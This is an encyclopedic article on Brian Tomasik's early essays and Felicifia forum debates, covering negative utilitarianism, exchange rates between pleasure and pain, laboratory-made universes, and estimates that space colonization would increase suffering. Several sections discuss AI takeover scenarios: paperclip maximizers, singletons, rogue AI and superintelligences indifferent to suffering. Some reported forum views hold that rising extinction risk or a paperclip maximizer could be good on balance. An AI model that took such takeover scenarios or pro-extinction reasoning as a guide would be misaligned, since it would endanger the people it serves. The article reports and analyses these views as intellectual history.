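# Brian Tomasik's early writing on Felicifia and utilitarian-essays.com

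## The essay site, the forum and the people who met there

Brian Tomasik, born in 1987, is an American writer on ethics who focuses on reducing suffering, including that of wild animals and of minds that do not exist yet. Between 2006 and 2014 he published essays at utilitarian-essays.com, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. From 2008 he also argued about many of the same questions on Felicifia, a small web forum for utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on total wellbeing. Many utilitarians who thought about the very long term concluded that humanity's survival mattered enormously, because humanity could one day fill the galaxy with happy people. Tomasik reasoned in much the same way but came to doubt that conclusion.

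### From school journal to website

The site grew out of the weekly 500-word journal entries that Tomasik wrote in 2003 for his 11th-grade English teacher, who introduced the class to Western philosophy. He continued writing such pieces after the school year ended, according to the history on his site, Essays on Reducing Suffering. In summer 2005 he sent a compilation to a few friends, and he kept adding to it. He still has the June 2006 version online as a record of what he believed at 19, and warns that some of it now seems naive to him.

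That June he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose internet manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) calls for abolishing suffering in all sentient life. Pearce wrote back asking how he could encourage Tomasik to get a website, and soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him. Tomasik learned HTML and began converting his essays.

Tomasik says he first called the site "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism". The article on him at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), gives the original name as "Utilitarian Essays", but his account is more reliable. In 2008, on a friend's advice, he renamed it "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he thought the word put people off, whereas almost everyone favors reducing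 suffering.

In October 2008, Tomasik answered questions about insects, hell and artificially created universes under his pen name, "Alan Dawrst", in an interview for a blog (The Hoover Hog, 2008). He put the probability that insects can suffer at about 0.2, but argued that the exact figure hardly mattered because, with some 10^18 insects alive, even a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected 10^12 suffering insects, more than a hundred for every human. Similar reasoning had led him, an atheist since about the age of six, to try to become a Christian, because he thought any nonzero chance of eternal punishment outweighs every finite loss. He called his beliefs "highly volatile" and said he would change religion if the evidence pointed elsewhere. Readers who think Pascal's wager is a mistake have reason to be a little wary here, because his arguments about the future also rely heavily on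 small probabilities of vast outcomes.

He was not enthusiastic about futurist predictions at the time. He told the interviewer that many intelligent people doubted the predicted technologies, and that it was "not at all obvious" to him that a computer simulation could be conscious. But he thought it was possible, and that this was enough reason to worry about simulated torture.

The site had a small audience, with about 145 unique page views a day by 2013. According to his short biography, Tomasik earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009, then spent four years at Microsoft improving Bing's search results, until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute. In September and October 2014 he moved the essays to reducing-suffering.org. Earlier, when he tried out some advertisements, Google's system had flagged utilitarian-essays.com, because of its name,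 as a business selling essays for students to plagiarize.

### The change of view in 2006

Tomasik says that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" in the manner of the philosopher Peter Singer. He thought happiness mattered a good deal and that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. During 2006 he dwelt on how bad suffering can be. Pearce's writings resonated with him, and he met a friend who felt that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to think that happiness "just couldn't compare" with experiences like torture.

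The change came from a shift in how he weighed the two things against each other, and he reports no new fact or proof behind it. Evidence could therefore settle only part of his later disputes with people who still had his old intuitions.

He had moved towards negative utilitarianism, a family of views. In its basic form, the view is that an act is right if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, traces the idea to remarks by Karl Popper, who denied that pain and pleasure are morally symmetrical. R. N. Smart gave the view its name and its best-known objection, that a consistent believer should want the world destroyed because this would cause much less suffering than letting ordinary life go on. Popper answered that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy.

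Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also took part in Felicifia, sorts negative utilitarian views by strength. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, even a pinprick. On the lexical-threshold version, which Ord attributes to Pearce, this limit applies only to suffering beyond some level of severity. On the mildest version, which Ord calls "weak" negative utilitarianism, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, who write on suffering-focused ethics, also use "weak negative" and give Tomasik's term, "negative-leaning", as an alternative.

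Someone who holds a negative-leaning view needs an exchange rate, which is how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given amount of pain. If H is the total happiness in some future, S is the total suffering and r is the exchange rate, the value of that future is H − rS, which is positive only when H/S is greater than r. A classical utilitarian sets r at 1. Two people who agree on every forecast about the future can still disagree about whether humanity should survive if they use different exchange rates. For example, a future with 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering is well worth having at an exchange rate of 10, but at 1,000 it would be better if it never happened.

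Ord objects to this formula because, he argues, H and S have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it means to say that suffering counts ten times as much. The only coherent common scale he can find is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering on that scale in return for 10 units of happiness. If happiness has a tenth of the moral weight of suffering, the 10 units count as only 1, the total is −4, and the trade is morally wrong even though it would leave everyone better off.

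His objection to the threshold version starts from a series of pains, running from agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold version must accept a sudden jump somewhere in the series, where one of two almost identical pains is infinitely worse than the other.

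I think the trade argument is the stronger of the two, but it leans on an assumption that Tomasik rejects.

Ord's argument assumes that a person judges whether a trade is worth it by considering their whole life. On a page about his websites, Tomasik says that he weighs each moment of experience separately. Someone who has 80 extremely pleasant years and 5 seconds of torture has done well overall, but Tomasik gives those 5 seconds very high priority because the person was extremely badly off during them. On that view, the person in the happy decades cannot consent on behalf of the person being tortured. Ord would find this hard to accept, and neither side has a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

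Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, sets out three intuitions about suffering that cannot all be true and shows that giving up one or another leads to the pure, lexical-threshold or negative-leaning view. He did not know which view he held, and thought it mattered little because all three have roughly the same practical implications. This is true for a negative-leaning utilitarian with a very high exchange rate, but one with a rate of 2 or 3 could welcome many futures that a pure negative utilitarian would want to prevent.

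### Two forums called Felicifia

Felicifia began as a blog by Seth Baum, an engineering student in Boston who later moved into geography. His first post, on 3 September 2006, explained that the name came from Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", a method for adding up pleasures and pains. According to the *Timeline of Felicifia*, the group forum launched late that year. By August 2008 activity had died down and Baum was asking users what to do with the site. Sasha Cooper, who posted there as Jinksy, compared software for a replacement, and around October Cooper and Ryan Carey opened a second forum, New Felicifia.

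Carey had just started medical school in Australia and had hardly known what utilitarianism meant a year or two earlier, as Carey (2012) recalled in *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*. The forum ran on Pearce's servers with technical help from James Evans, and both men also helped Tomasik with his essay site.

Tomasik's account dates from 28 October 2008. It has 1,130 posts in the archive, compared with 1,065 for Cooper, who now posted as Arepo, and 682 for Carey. Besides the far future, the forum's main subjects included wild-animal suffering and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In 2012 Arepo could not remember a single flame war, so the forum seems to have been civil.

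Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, lists forum members who stayed active in effective altruism, including Carl Shulman and Robert Wiblin. Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, worked for a time at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Wiblin, an Australian with a background in economics, interviewed Tomasik in 2012 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Two Swiss participants, Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor, matter for the later debates. Mannino is a philosopher and organizer of effective altruism in Switzerland, and Gloor went on to research suffering risks at the Foundational Research Institute.

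Carey stepped down in late 2012 and handed the forum to Peter Hurford. By then, Anthis recalls, most of the community was moving to social media. Tomasik wanted to keep Felicifia going, partly because search engines did not index discussions on Facebook. The Effective Altruism Forum opened on 10 September 2014, as Carey wrote in *10 reasons to explore the new effective altruism forum*. In October, Hurford announced that Felicifia would take no new users. Given the timing, the two events may be connected.

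### The vocabulary of the debates

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk, a wider term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers anything that permanently and drastically reduces the good that Earth-originating life could achieve. People often used the two terms interchangeably, which caused confusion. A commenter in the forum discussion *It's possible that preventing human extinction is net negative* gives the example of humans surviving and eating vast numbers of suffering animals forever, which would be an existential catastrophe without human extinction.

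An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The term came after most of the Felicifia debates. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) compare it with existential risk in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. An event can be an s-risk without being an existential risk. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk because the suffering far exceeds any in history, but it is not an existential risk because the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one and nearly all the good survives.

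Three more terms concern who or what controls the future. "Friendly AI" was the period's name for a superintelligent AI that acts on human values. The standard contrasting example was the paperclip maximizer, a powerful AI with a goal that humans find worthless, such as turning all available matter into paperclips. Tomasik used this example in 2008 to make the ethical point that nothing he could say to such a machine would make it start caring about suffering. A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, is a single agent or governing structure with control at the highest level. It might be a world government or an AI, and its values matter a great deal because it could restrain evolutionary competition.

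### What survives of the texts

Tomasik archived what he could recover of the first forum and added a *History of Old Felicifia* (2018), but only part of the forum survives. The second forum is better preserved, partly because people worried about losing it while it was still online. In February 2012, Tomasik noted in *Felicifia backups* that the Internet Archive had saved the site only six times in 2011 and not at all since. Carey made full copies that April. The forum went offline in 2018, and Louis Francini has maintained a complete archive since 2020.

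Tomasik's own revisions are a harder problem, because he edits essays in place as his views change. Some of his opening posts on the forum also carry later updates. He wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) in December 2011, made major changes in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and last edited it in July 2019, so a given sentence in it could come from any of those dates. The "last nontrivial update" line at the top of his essays does not help much, since it shows only that he changed something substantial, and he says he does not reread the whole piece each time. He also sometimes returns to views he had dropped, so a passage that matches his early views may have been written later.

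Other people's replies are often better evidence of what Tomasik first wrote, because they quote his words as they stood at the time. The 2008 interview is also useful in this way, because it preserves his answers from before most of the forum debates.

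## Early arguments about funding AI research and creating universes

In *Charities* (5 July 2009), Tomasik asked the members of Felicifia how he should donate at least $15,000 a year. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals but knew of no organization that did so. His alternatives included Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets about factory farming, and a campaign to extend American humane-slaughter law to poultry. He roughly estimated that the campaign would spare the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters per dollar, compared with at most 358 for the leaflets. He also considered the Singularity Institute but wondered whether a donation would fund any research that would not happen anyway.

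Two weeks later, after a good deal of private email, he was leaning towards the Singularity Institute. On 19 July he told the forum that he had started a new thread asking readers why the institute was not the best charity for utilitarians.

### The case for the Singularity Institute

Tomasik began by arguing that a discovery can easily overturn a utilitarian's priorities. Some years earlier, he had realized that animals feel pain. He thought research might reveal another kind of being that suffers, and if such beings outnumbered all known sentient creatures by several orders of magnitude, helping them could become the most important thing anyone could do.

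He then argued that humans had a small chance of transforming their future light cone, the region of space and time that anything done now can reach, and so affecting far more sentient beings than will ever live on Earth. The number of beings was so large that the expected value was enormous even though the chance was small.

The institute also offered a research project, arranged by Tomasik, for utilitarians who wanted to prevent suffering on a vast scale, possibly even beyond our light cone. He acknowledged that the Singularity, meaning the arrival of machine intelligence far beyond ours, might be very improbable, that the institute might have almost no influence on it, and that friendly AI might never succeed. He still thought the stakes were large enough to outweigh these objections.

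Arepo thought Tomasik was paying too little attention to how long shots can fail. In August Arepo posted 17 ways, each with a multiplier for the expected value of a donation. AI might arrive much later than expected (1/2), or differ so much from what the institute imagined that its solutions would be irrelevant (1/3). Wealthy backers might make a small donation redundant (1/8). The researchers might misjudge something critical because they had invented so many of their figures (1/20). Together, the 17 multipliers reduce the expected value to about 1/144,000,000 of the original. Tomasik replied that even with a multiplier of 10^-15, work on the future would be far better than donating to Fred Hollows, a charity that treats blindness.

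If one grants his estimate of the stakes, that reply answers any list of practical objections, since Arepo's total is still millions of times larger than 10^-15. It does not resolve doubt about whether the donation does good or harm. One of Arepo's 17 items was the possibility that an AI that wiped out all life would be doing a good thing, because life contains more suffering than happiness. Arepo multiplied by 3/4 to account for this, but a one-in-four chance that survival is bad removes more than a quarter of the value. If the bad futures are as bad as the good ones are good, the multiplier should be 3/4 − 1/4, or 1/2, and if they are three times as bad, it should be zero. Someone who gives suffering extra weight could easily get a negative multiplier, and the huge stakes would then count against the donation.

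By 15 August, Tomasik had already committed to the institute, though only for one year. He had been willing to accept strange conclusions from this kind of calculation before. In 2008 The Hoover Hog asked him about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Tomasik answered that if an accurate calculation favored handing over $5, "so be it".

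### A friendly AI and the spread of wildlife

Tomasik raised the most serious objection himself in the post that opened the 2009 thread. He gave heavy weight to pain, cared more about animals than most people do, and thought very few people shared his values. He could therefore imagine a superintelligent friendly AI making things much worse. If its designers felt an urge to spread life, or had never thought much about what animals go through, the AI might multiply wild animals throughout the universe or in new universes.

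In Tomasik's example, an AI causes harm by faithfully carrying out its makers' wishes, whereas people who worry about losing control of an AI fear that it will pursue a goal its makers never intended. Better engineering would not prevent the harm in his example, and might make it more likely, by making it more certain that people indifferent to animals got their way. Changing what people care about before anyone builds such a machine could prevent it, so he asked at what point spreading concern for animal suffering became better than funding general research.

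In 2009 he still favored the institute, because several of its members leaned strongly utilitarian and their outlook was much closer to his than the general public's. Their utilitarianism is not very reassuring, since a utilitarian who thinks most wild animals have decent lives could welcome a universe full of them. By July 2011 Tomasik was giving his yearly donation to Vegan Outreach instead. He hoped that people who came to care about farmed animals would eventually care about wild ones, an idea he later developed into a broader case for values spreading.

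### Universes made in a laboratory

Some physical theories suggest that people could literally create a universe from a small amount of matter, and Tomasik wrote an essay arguing that this would be a moral catastrophe. By 29 October 2008, The Hoover Hog was asking him about the "considerable thought" he had devoted to the subject. He has since revised the essay, which now quotes a book from 2017.

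The physics of creating universes comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded exponentially. Inflating space keeps the same energy density as it grows, so a tiny patch can swell to the size of the observable universe and gain a huge amount of energy. Andrei Linde, one of the theory's founders, has suggested that a milligram of matter in this state might be enough to start the process, which would then reproduce itself and make infinitely many universes.

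The hard part is starting the patch. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, on plausible assumptions, this would require an initial singularity, a point where the known laws of physics break down. They thought quantum tunneling might avoid the need for one. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and his colleagues proposed starting from a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and crashing other particles into it to add mass. No one has found a monopole, and present accelerators are too weak to make one. If the method worked, the new universe would separate from ours, and the experimenters would see only a microscopic black hole that soon vanished.

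Tomasik's argument needs chance as well as an infinite number of universes, because an infinite set need not include every possibility. The infinite sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, for example, includes no even numbers. According to the theory, random quantum processes set the starting conditions of each universe. Suppose an event has a probability p greater than zero of happening in each universe. The probability that it happens in none of N independent universes is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With infinitely many independent universes, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the event will almost surely happen infinitely often. If there are only finitely many possible histories of a given length, as some cosmologists hold, this applies to our entire history, so there would be infinitely many Holocausts. Even without that assumption, there would be infinite suffering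 as long as a random universe has some chance of containing any.

Tomasik conceded to The Hoover Hog that there would be infinite happiness too. He expected suffering to dominate because simple sentient life probably arises on many more planets than intelligent life does, and because the smallest animals tend to have far more offspring than can survive. He said he would rather not exist than be a fly that lives for a few weeks and dies of venom in a spider's web. His case therefore relies a good deal on small animals being able to suffer, which he thought unlikely for insects.

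Tomasik thought it unlikely that humans or their descendants would ever create universes, but he considered the probability non-negligible and gave no numerical estimate. He cites the physicists Alex Vilenkin, who thought it possible in principle, and Guth, who thought it looked a little less likely than it had ten years earlier. The creators would gain nothing practical, since they could not enter the new universe or draw energy from it, but Tomasik feared that they would find the project exciting. When he surveyed about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 37 favored creating universes and 62 did not. An AI might have stronger reasons to create them; for example, a paperclip maximizer that cared about paperclips in every universe could want as many universes as possible.

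Tomasik concluded that creating infinitely many universes would be infinitely bad, but this does not follow from the formula H − rS unless happiness counts for nothing. Happiness and suffering would both be infinite, so the subtraction has no defined answer, whatever the exchange rate.

Even a pure negative utilitarian has a problem if the world is already infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, which had circulated in draft since 2003, Bostrom (2011) notes that modern cosmology allows for an infinite number of happy and sad people. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change its size, and adding an infinite amount may not either. Theories that judge acts by total value therefore seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

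Shulman made a similar objection to Tomasik's argument. He thought baby universes were a remote possibility, and pointed out that infinite suffering and happiness would exist with or without them. Creating new universes could at most change the measure of suffering and happiness, which is roughly their share of the whole, and on some accounts it would not even do that.

Tomasik answered with an analogy in which every whole number has a bubble above it, and every multiple of 25 then gets a second. There now seem to be more bubbles, although the standard way of comparing infinite sets treats both collections as the same size. The average also rises from 1 bubble per number to 1.04. But the average depends on the order of the numbers, and would be 1.5 if multiples of 25 alternated with all the others. Universes may not have a natural order as whole numbers do, so the analogy does not really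 answer Shulman. Tomasik said he might change his mind, and that he might prefer that people who are not focused on reducing suffering agree with Shulman, because they would then have less reason to create universes.

### Two threads on existential risk

In 2011 other members asked directly whether utilitarians should want humanity to survive. On 19 April, the pseudonymous Hedonic Treader (2011) opened *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* with an estimate that space colonization could add about 10^41 years of life. Hedonic Treader objected that Bostrom and others too readily assumed those lives would be worth living, and concluded that increases in existential risk are generally good from a negative utilitarian perspective.

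Jesper Östman, another regular, replied within the hour that, at first sight, fairly happy space colonizers seemed far more probable than severely tortured ones. He added that even a negative utilitarian might favor colonization if vast numbers of suffering aliens were within reach, because humans could help them. Another member, DanielLC, thought that people would not build a society that made them unhappy if they could avoid it, or waste limited energy on wild animals. Carey, who weighed happiness and suffering equally, was unsure whether people currently do more good than harm, but he wanted to reduce the risk because he thought they would probably become more ethical.

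Östman's claim is plausible for the colonizers, but they might be a small minority of the minds in a colonized galaxy. Tomasik replied on 23 April that a civilization might also use a good part of its computing power on processes that suffer, either because suffering helps a program learn or because scientists run conscious simulations. Östman expected competition among digital workers to favor those who loved their jobs over miserable slaves, but he worried that crude learning by reward and punishment might work best. Hedonic Treader thought it crucial to know how far such minds could run on rewards without punishment, which nobody in the thread could answer.

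Tomasik declined to take a side on existential risk and said he preferred to support work that would make any surviving descendants more likely to reduce suffering. He added that, considering Earth alone, human survival could well be good on balance, because people destroy habitats where wild animals would otherwise live and suffer.

On 21 September, Recumbent (2011) used a spreadsheet to compare causes by their benefit per dollar in *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks*. He later posted a talk he had given under the name David Denkenberger, as an engineering PhD candidate. He gave a 1% chance that minds would come to run on computers and a 10% chance that civilization would build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Those chances alone gave at least 10^30 expected future minds. Preventing physics accidents, runaway nanotechnology, a giant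 asteroid impact or a bad Singularity then came out far ahead of other causes by the values of economists, people who care about biodiversity and utilitarians who want to maximize happiness. Some of his inputs were uncertain by more than ten orders of magnitude.

He called negative utilitarians "the difficulty", because they could see these disasters as good. But he thought he might persuade them that if some civilization was likely to colonize the galaxy anyway, and humans would cause less suffering than a typical one, they should want humans to survive. Östman liked the argument but pointed out that it did not show that preventing extinction should come before increasing the chance of a future without suffering.

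Tomasik doubted that humans would do better than the alternatives. On 2 October he wrote that people are kinder to each other than nature is to wild animals, but that they are also more likely to create minds like their own, which can suffer, and to torture each other in wars. A paperclip maximizer would probably not need sentient minds.

They also disagreed about animals. Weighting suffering by brain size, Recumbent estimated that wild animals could suffer about as much in total as humans, give or take a factor of 100. Tomasik was not sure brain size was the right measure. He also calculated that if ants are typical insects, the world's insects have 2,500 times as many neurons as all humans combined. Recumbent asked if Tomasik seriously thought that improving the odds of human survival was bad. Tomasik said he leaned towards a form of negative utilitarianism, though he had earlier said he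 would not actively support human extinction.

Recumbent suggested working with the Singularity Institute to make AI friendly to all sentient beings. Tomasik had chosen the institute for his donation two years earlier, but he now thought it had a minuscule chance of building such an AI itself. He thought it could at best influence public debate, partly to make a paperclip maximizer less likely, and he was not keen on that goal. On 16 October he put the chance of a paperclip maximizer at perhaps 15% and said that, from a negative-leaning point of view, one could plausibly be good for wild animals on balance.

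## The 2011 list of bad futures and Carl Shulman's reply

Robert Wiblin had asked for concrete examples of futures containing a lot of suffering. On 13 December 2011 Tomasik answered on Felicifia with three short scenarios and asked other members what they would add. He did not claim that the scenarios covered most of what might happen, but hoped they would get people thinking.

He kept adding to the post until March 2013. It now begins with an introduction from December 2012, followed by the 2011 scenarios. Below the scenarios, he added his ideas about what to do, a reply to a rebuttal by Shulman, and an estimate of how likely space colonization is to increase suffering.

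### Wildlife, simulations and subroutines

In the wildlife scenario, humans settle other planets and take wildlife with them. They might terraform planets, altering them so that Earth life can live there, and some might seed life throughout the galaxy. Tomasik guessed that most sentient creatures never evolve into anything superintelligent, so most of the new living planets would be full of animals that starve and eat each other, with no one there able to help them.

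In the simulation scenario, our descendants have enormous computing power and might use it to simulate their own history, including its torture chambers and death camps. Tomasik expected scientists to run even more simulations of creatures that never existed, to learn what kinds of minds are possible. Many of these creatures would be reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from reward and punishment. A simple example might be a simulated mouse learning to avoid a cat, and a sufficiently self-aware version might be terrified of being eaten.

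Tomasik credited the idea of suffering subroutines to Shulman. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job for the rest. An advanced AI might run simple reinforcement learners on a huge scale because they are very useful for some part of its work. If they were similar enough to whatever produces pain in our brains, they would suffer too, even if nobody intended or noticed it.

Shulman added that humane motives could prevent it where there was little competition. Under heavy competition, a civilization that chose a less efficient design to spare its subroutines might lose out to one that did not.

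### Who would control the future

Tomasik took this up when he returned to the post in December 2012. He complained that people working on extinction risk often assumed that if humanity survived, human values would control the future. He thought it more likely that Darwinian forces would outcompete humans. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" had described such a future, in which ruthlessly efficient agents replace beings that spend time on fun and relationships. Tomasik concluded that preventing an asteroid strike or a nanotechnology disaster would mainly raise the chance that something indifferent to human values took over the galaxy.

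He gave no probability for this at the time. In another March 2013 Felicifia essay, he wrote that a singleton might be more than 25% likely if humans survive, and that Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not. If Bostrom was right, uncontrolled Darwinian competition would be less likely than Tomasik supposed, because a singleton could restrain it.

But a future run on human values would require more than a singleton. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the essay that grew out of the thread, Tomasik notes that the singleton would also have to avoid pursuing some pointless goal, keep its values stable as it modified itself, and have designers who cared about more than their own gain. If a singleton had a 50% chance, and each of the other three conditions had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of such a future would be only about 17%.

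Some people hoped that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubted that any such truth existed, and he saw no reason why a superintelligence would care about it even if it did. He pointed out that many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. A believer in moral truth could reply that these people don't fully understand what they know, but that would not show that an AI with quite different motives would care. Shulman seems to have agreed on this point, since the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a 2010 paper he wrote with Joshua Fox called "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence".

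Tomasik considered working towards a global singleton that would keep humans in control, but he was not sure that this would reduce suffering. An AI with alien values might simulate nature to learn about science or about other minds. Humans might do so for the same reasons, and also because they find nature beautiful or want to see how their ancestors lived. As he had argued in 2011, they would also tend to create minds like their own, which can suffer. But humans are more likely to care whether those minds are in pain, and Tomasik acknowledged that an unfriendly AI would probably feel no remorse.

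For the time being, Tomasik preferred values spreading. He wanted people to care about wild animals and artificial minds that neither look nor act human. He was working with friends to start a charity for wild animals. He could say that he too was reducing existential risk in Bostrom's wider sense, though not by preventing extinction.

This plan works only if human values end up in control, which he had just argued was unlikely. That makes it less valuable, but it would probably do little harm if other forces won. By Tomasik's argument, preventing extinction could do substantial harm in that case.

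### Shulman's rebuttal and the exchange rate

Shulman posted a detailed rebuttal in the thread on 8 December 2012. Tomasik's opening post links to it without repeating its arguments, and includes only the conclusion of his own reply. In that conclusion, Tomasik said Shulman's arguments had made him think it more likely that the future would be good on balance for people who minded extreme pain less than he did.

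In a blog post that year, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) had discussed "hedonium" and "dolorium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible for the energy it uses. He argued that the two would be equally efficient. If so, the balance between them would depend largely on what the builders wanted, and many more people want to create happiness than misery. Knutsson (2017) accepted that it may be possible to create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than any human can, but disagreed with what Shulman wrote about efficiency and symmetry.

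In September, Shulman published a post called "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". If the title is right, competition would put little pressure on colonizers to give up happiness, which would weaken Tomasik's argument about Darwinian forces.

Tomasik replied to the rebuttal the same day. He said most of Shulman's points made no difference to negative-leaning utilitarians, and gave his own exchange rate as an example. He would need thousands of years of happy life before he agreed to one minute of burning at the stake. Two thousand years is about a billion minutes, so even if a minute of burning is 10,000 times as intense as a minute of ordinary happiness, his exchange rate is about 100,000.

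He thought the expected amounts of future happiness and suffering were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other. These amounts are averages over all the ways things might go, so the actual future could still be very one-sided. For example, if two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering and the other with the amounts reversed, the expected amount of each is 500.5, even though one will vastly outweigh the other. At an exchange rate of 100,000, even a future with 1,000 times as much happiness as suffering would be very bad.

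Tomasik conceded that people with a milder exchange rate could be more hopeful. He wasn't sure the future would be good on balance even by their standards, but Shulman had made him think this more likely. They might still do more good by improving the future than by making it more likely to exist. He thought shaping the future was the only option for negative-leaning utilitarians.

### The 75% estimate

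On 24 March 2013, Tomasik estimated a roughly 75% chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduced. Days earlier, in the other Felicifia essay, he had said about 70%, so neither figure should be taken as very precise.

A friend asked him to explain his reasoning. He went through the ways colonization might reduce suffering and looked for an opposite effect for each. Pearce had suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, alien life might be mostly bacteria and plants, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. Humans could also spread animals that we already know can suffer, perhaps to many planets where life would never have started by itself. It would be easier to send capsules of simple life than machines that could look after an ecosystem.

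Humans might also persuade aliens to treat their simulated minds better. Tomasik thought humans were probably more empathetic than the average civilization. But they would also run their own simulations, which were more likely to contain minds whose suffering he cared about.

He had also changed his mind about whether a paperclip maximizer would need sentient minds. He now argued that a generally intelligent one would want to do science, simulate other minds and fight its rivals, and might well run suffering subroutines. He was no longer sure whether a paperclip maximizer would be better or worse than a friendly AI.

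Tomasik thought that most future suffering would probably come from something nobody had thought of. Some people took this kind of ignorance as a reason to keep humanity going. They argued that survival has option value, because future people who know more can stop if colonization turns out to be bad and go ahead if it turns out to be good.

Tomasik replied that this assumed future people would do the right thing. If they discovered a vast new source of computing power, he expected most of them to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He also did not want to wait for certainty, because within a few decades it might be too late to change course.

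The argument depends on what future decision-makers do. Suppose colonization has a 70% chance of being bad, with a value of −1, and a 30% chance of being good, with a value of +1, while not colonizing has a value of 0. If people go ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If they find out which it is and colonize only if it is good, the expected value is +0.3. If they always go ahead in the good case but stop in only a fraction q of the bad cases, it is 0.3 − 0.7(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 57%. Everyone would also have to stop, since a single group that went ahead could colonize the galaxy.

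Tomasik's 75% figure leaves out happiness. A future with a trillion new happy people and one more tortured person would count as causing more suffering than it reduced. He had titled this part of the post "Why a post-human civilization is likely to cause net suffering", but many readers would take "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness.

He later admitted that he had worded a similar question poorly in a questionnaire that he and others answered. Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, gave a 1% probability that colonization would create more suffering than happiness and a 99% probability that it would increase suffering. Stafforini has since disowned both numbers, but they show that the two questions can have very different answers.

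In the same discussion, Tomasik put the chance that human-inspired colonization would create more suffering than happiness at slightly less than 50%, weighing the two as a typical classical utilitarian would. He saw no strong reason to expect a random collection of minds to be happy or unhappy overall. A fairly equal society could make most of its members happy even if they were selfish, but history has many examples of a powerful few ruling over people whose welfare they largely ignored. He added that extreme outcomes might dominate the expected value, and that very good ones were plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

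He therefore leaned slightly towards the optimists' forecast when he used their weights, so most of his remaining disagreement with them came from his exchange rate.

### From thread to essay

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik lowered the estimate to about 70% and clarified that this figure did not account for happiness or any compromise with people who favor colonization. At Shulman's urging, he also added an argument for cooperating with them.

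The description of suffering subroutines is nearly the same as in the thread, but Tomasik removed the credit to Shulman and the point about humane motives. He added wars to the section on simulations. An AI planning for a conflict might simulate huge numbers of possible battles, in enough detail that the simulated fighters could suffer.

The essay also has a better argument for expecting suffering to increase. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilization that captured most of this energy could run vastly more minds than exist in nature. Tomasik therefore expected colonization to increase total suffering, even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals, and people were determined to save them, unless each unit of computation involved very little suffering. Unlike his earlier comparisons,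 this argument does not depend on whether aliens exist or what they are like.

But if aliens would colonize our region anyway, human colonization might still be the lesser evil. Tomasik worked through an example in which colonization by compassionate humans has a value of −0.5 and alien colonization a value of −1. Let P be the probability that aliens come if humans stay at home. Let Q be the probability that uncompassionate forces take over the colonization that starts from Earth, which then also has a value of −1. Human colonization is better when

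−Q − 0.5(1 − Q) > −P,

or P > 0.5 + 0.5Q. With Q at 0.5, which Tomasik thought might be too low, P has to be above 75%. He found it hard to be that confident, given how little anyone knows about why we have not seen aliens.

He then considered that a rogue AI might do more harm than ordinary aliens, or less, and assumed that aliens were as likely as humans to create one. If a rogue AI causes no suffering, P needs to be above only 50%. If it is ten times as bad as ordinary alien colonization, the threshold rises to about 95%. Tomasik gave these calculations as one of his main reasons for remaining unsure whether human colonization would be good or bad.

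In the thread, he had made another argument about aliens, using evidential decision theory, under which people should treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others like them. If humans decide not to colonize, aliens who think in similar ways may be more likely to decide the same. He became less interested in this argument, and in the essay he says it is probably quite weak.

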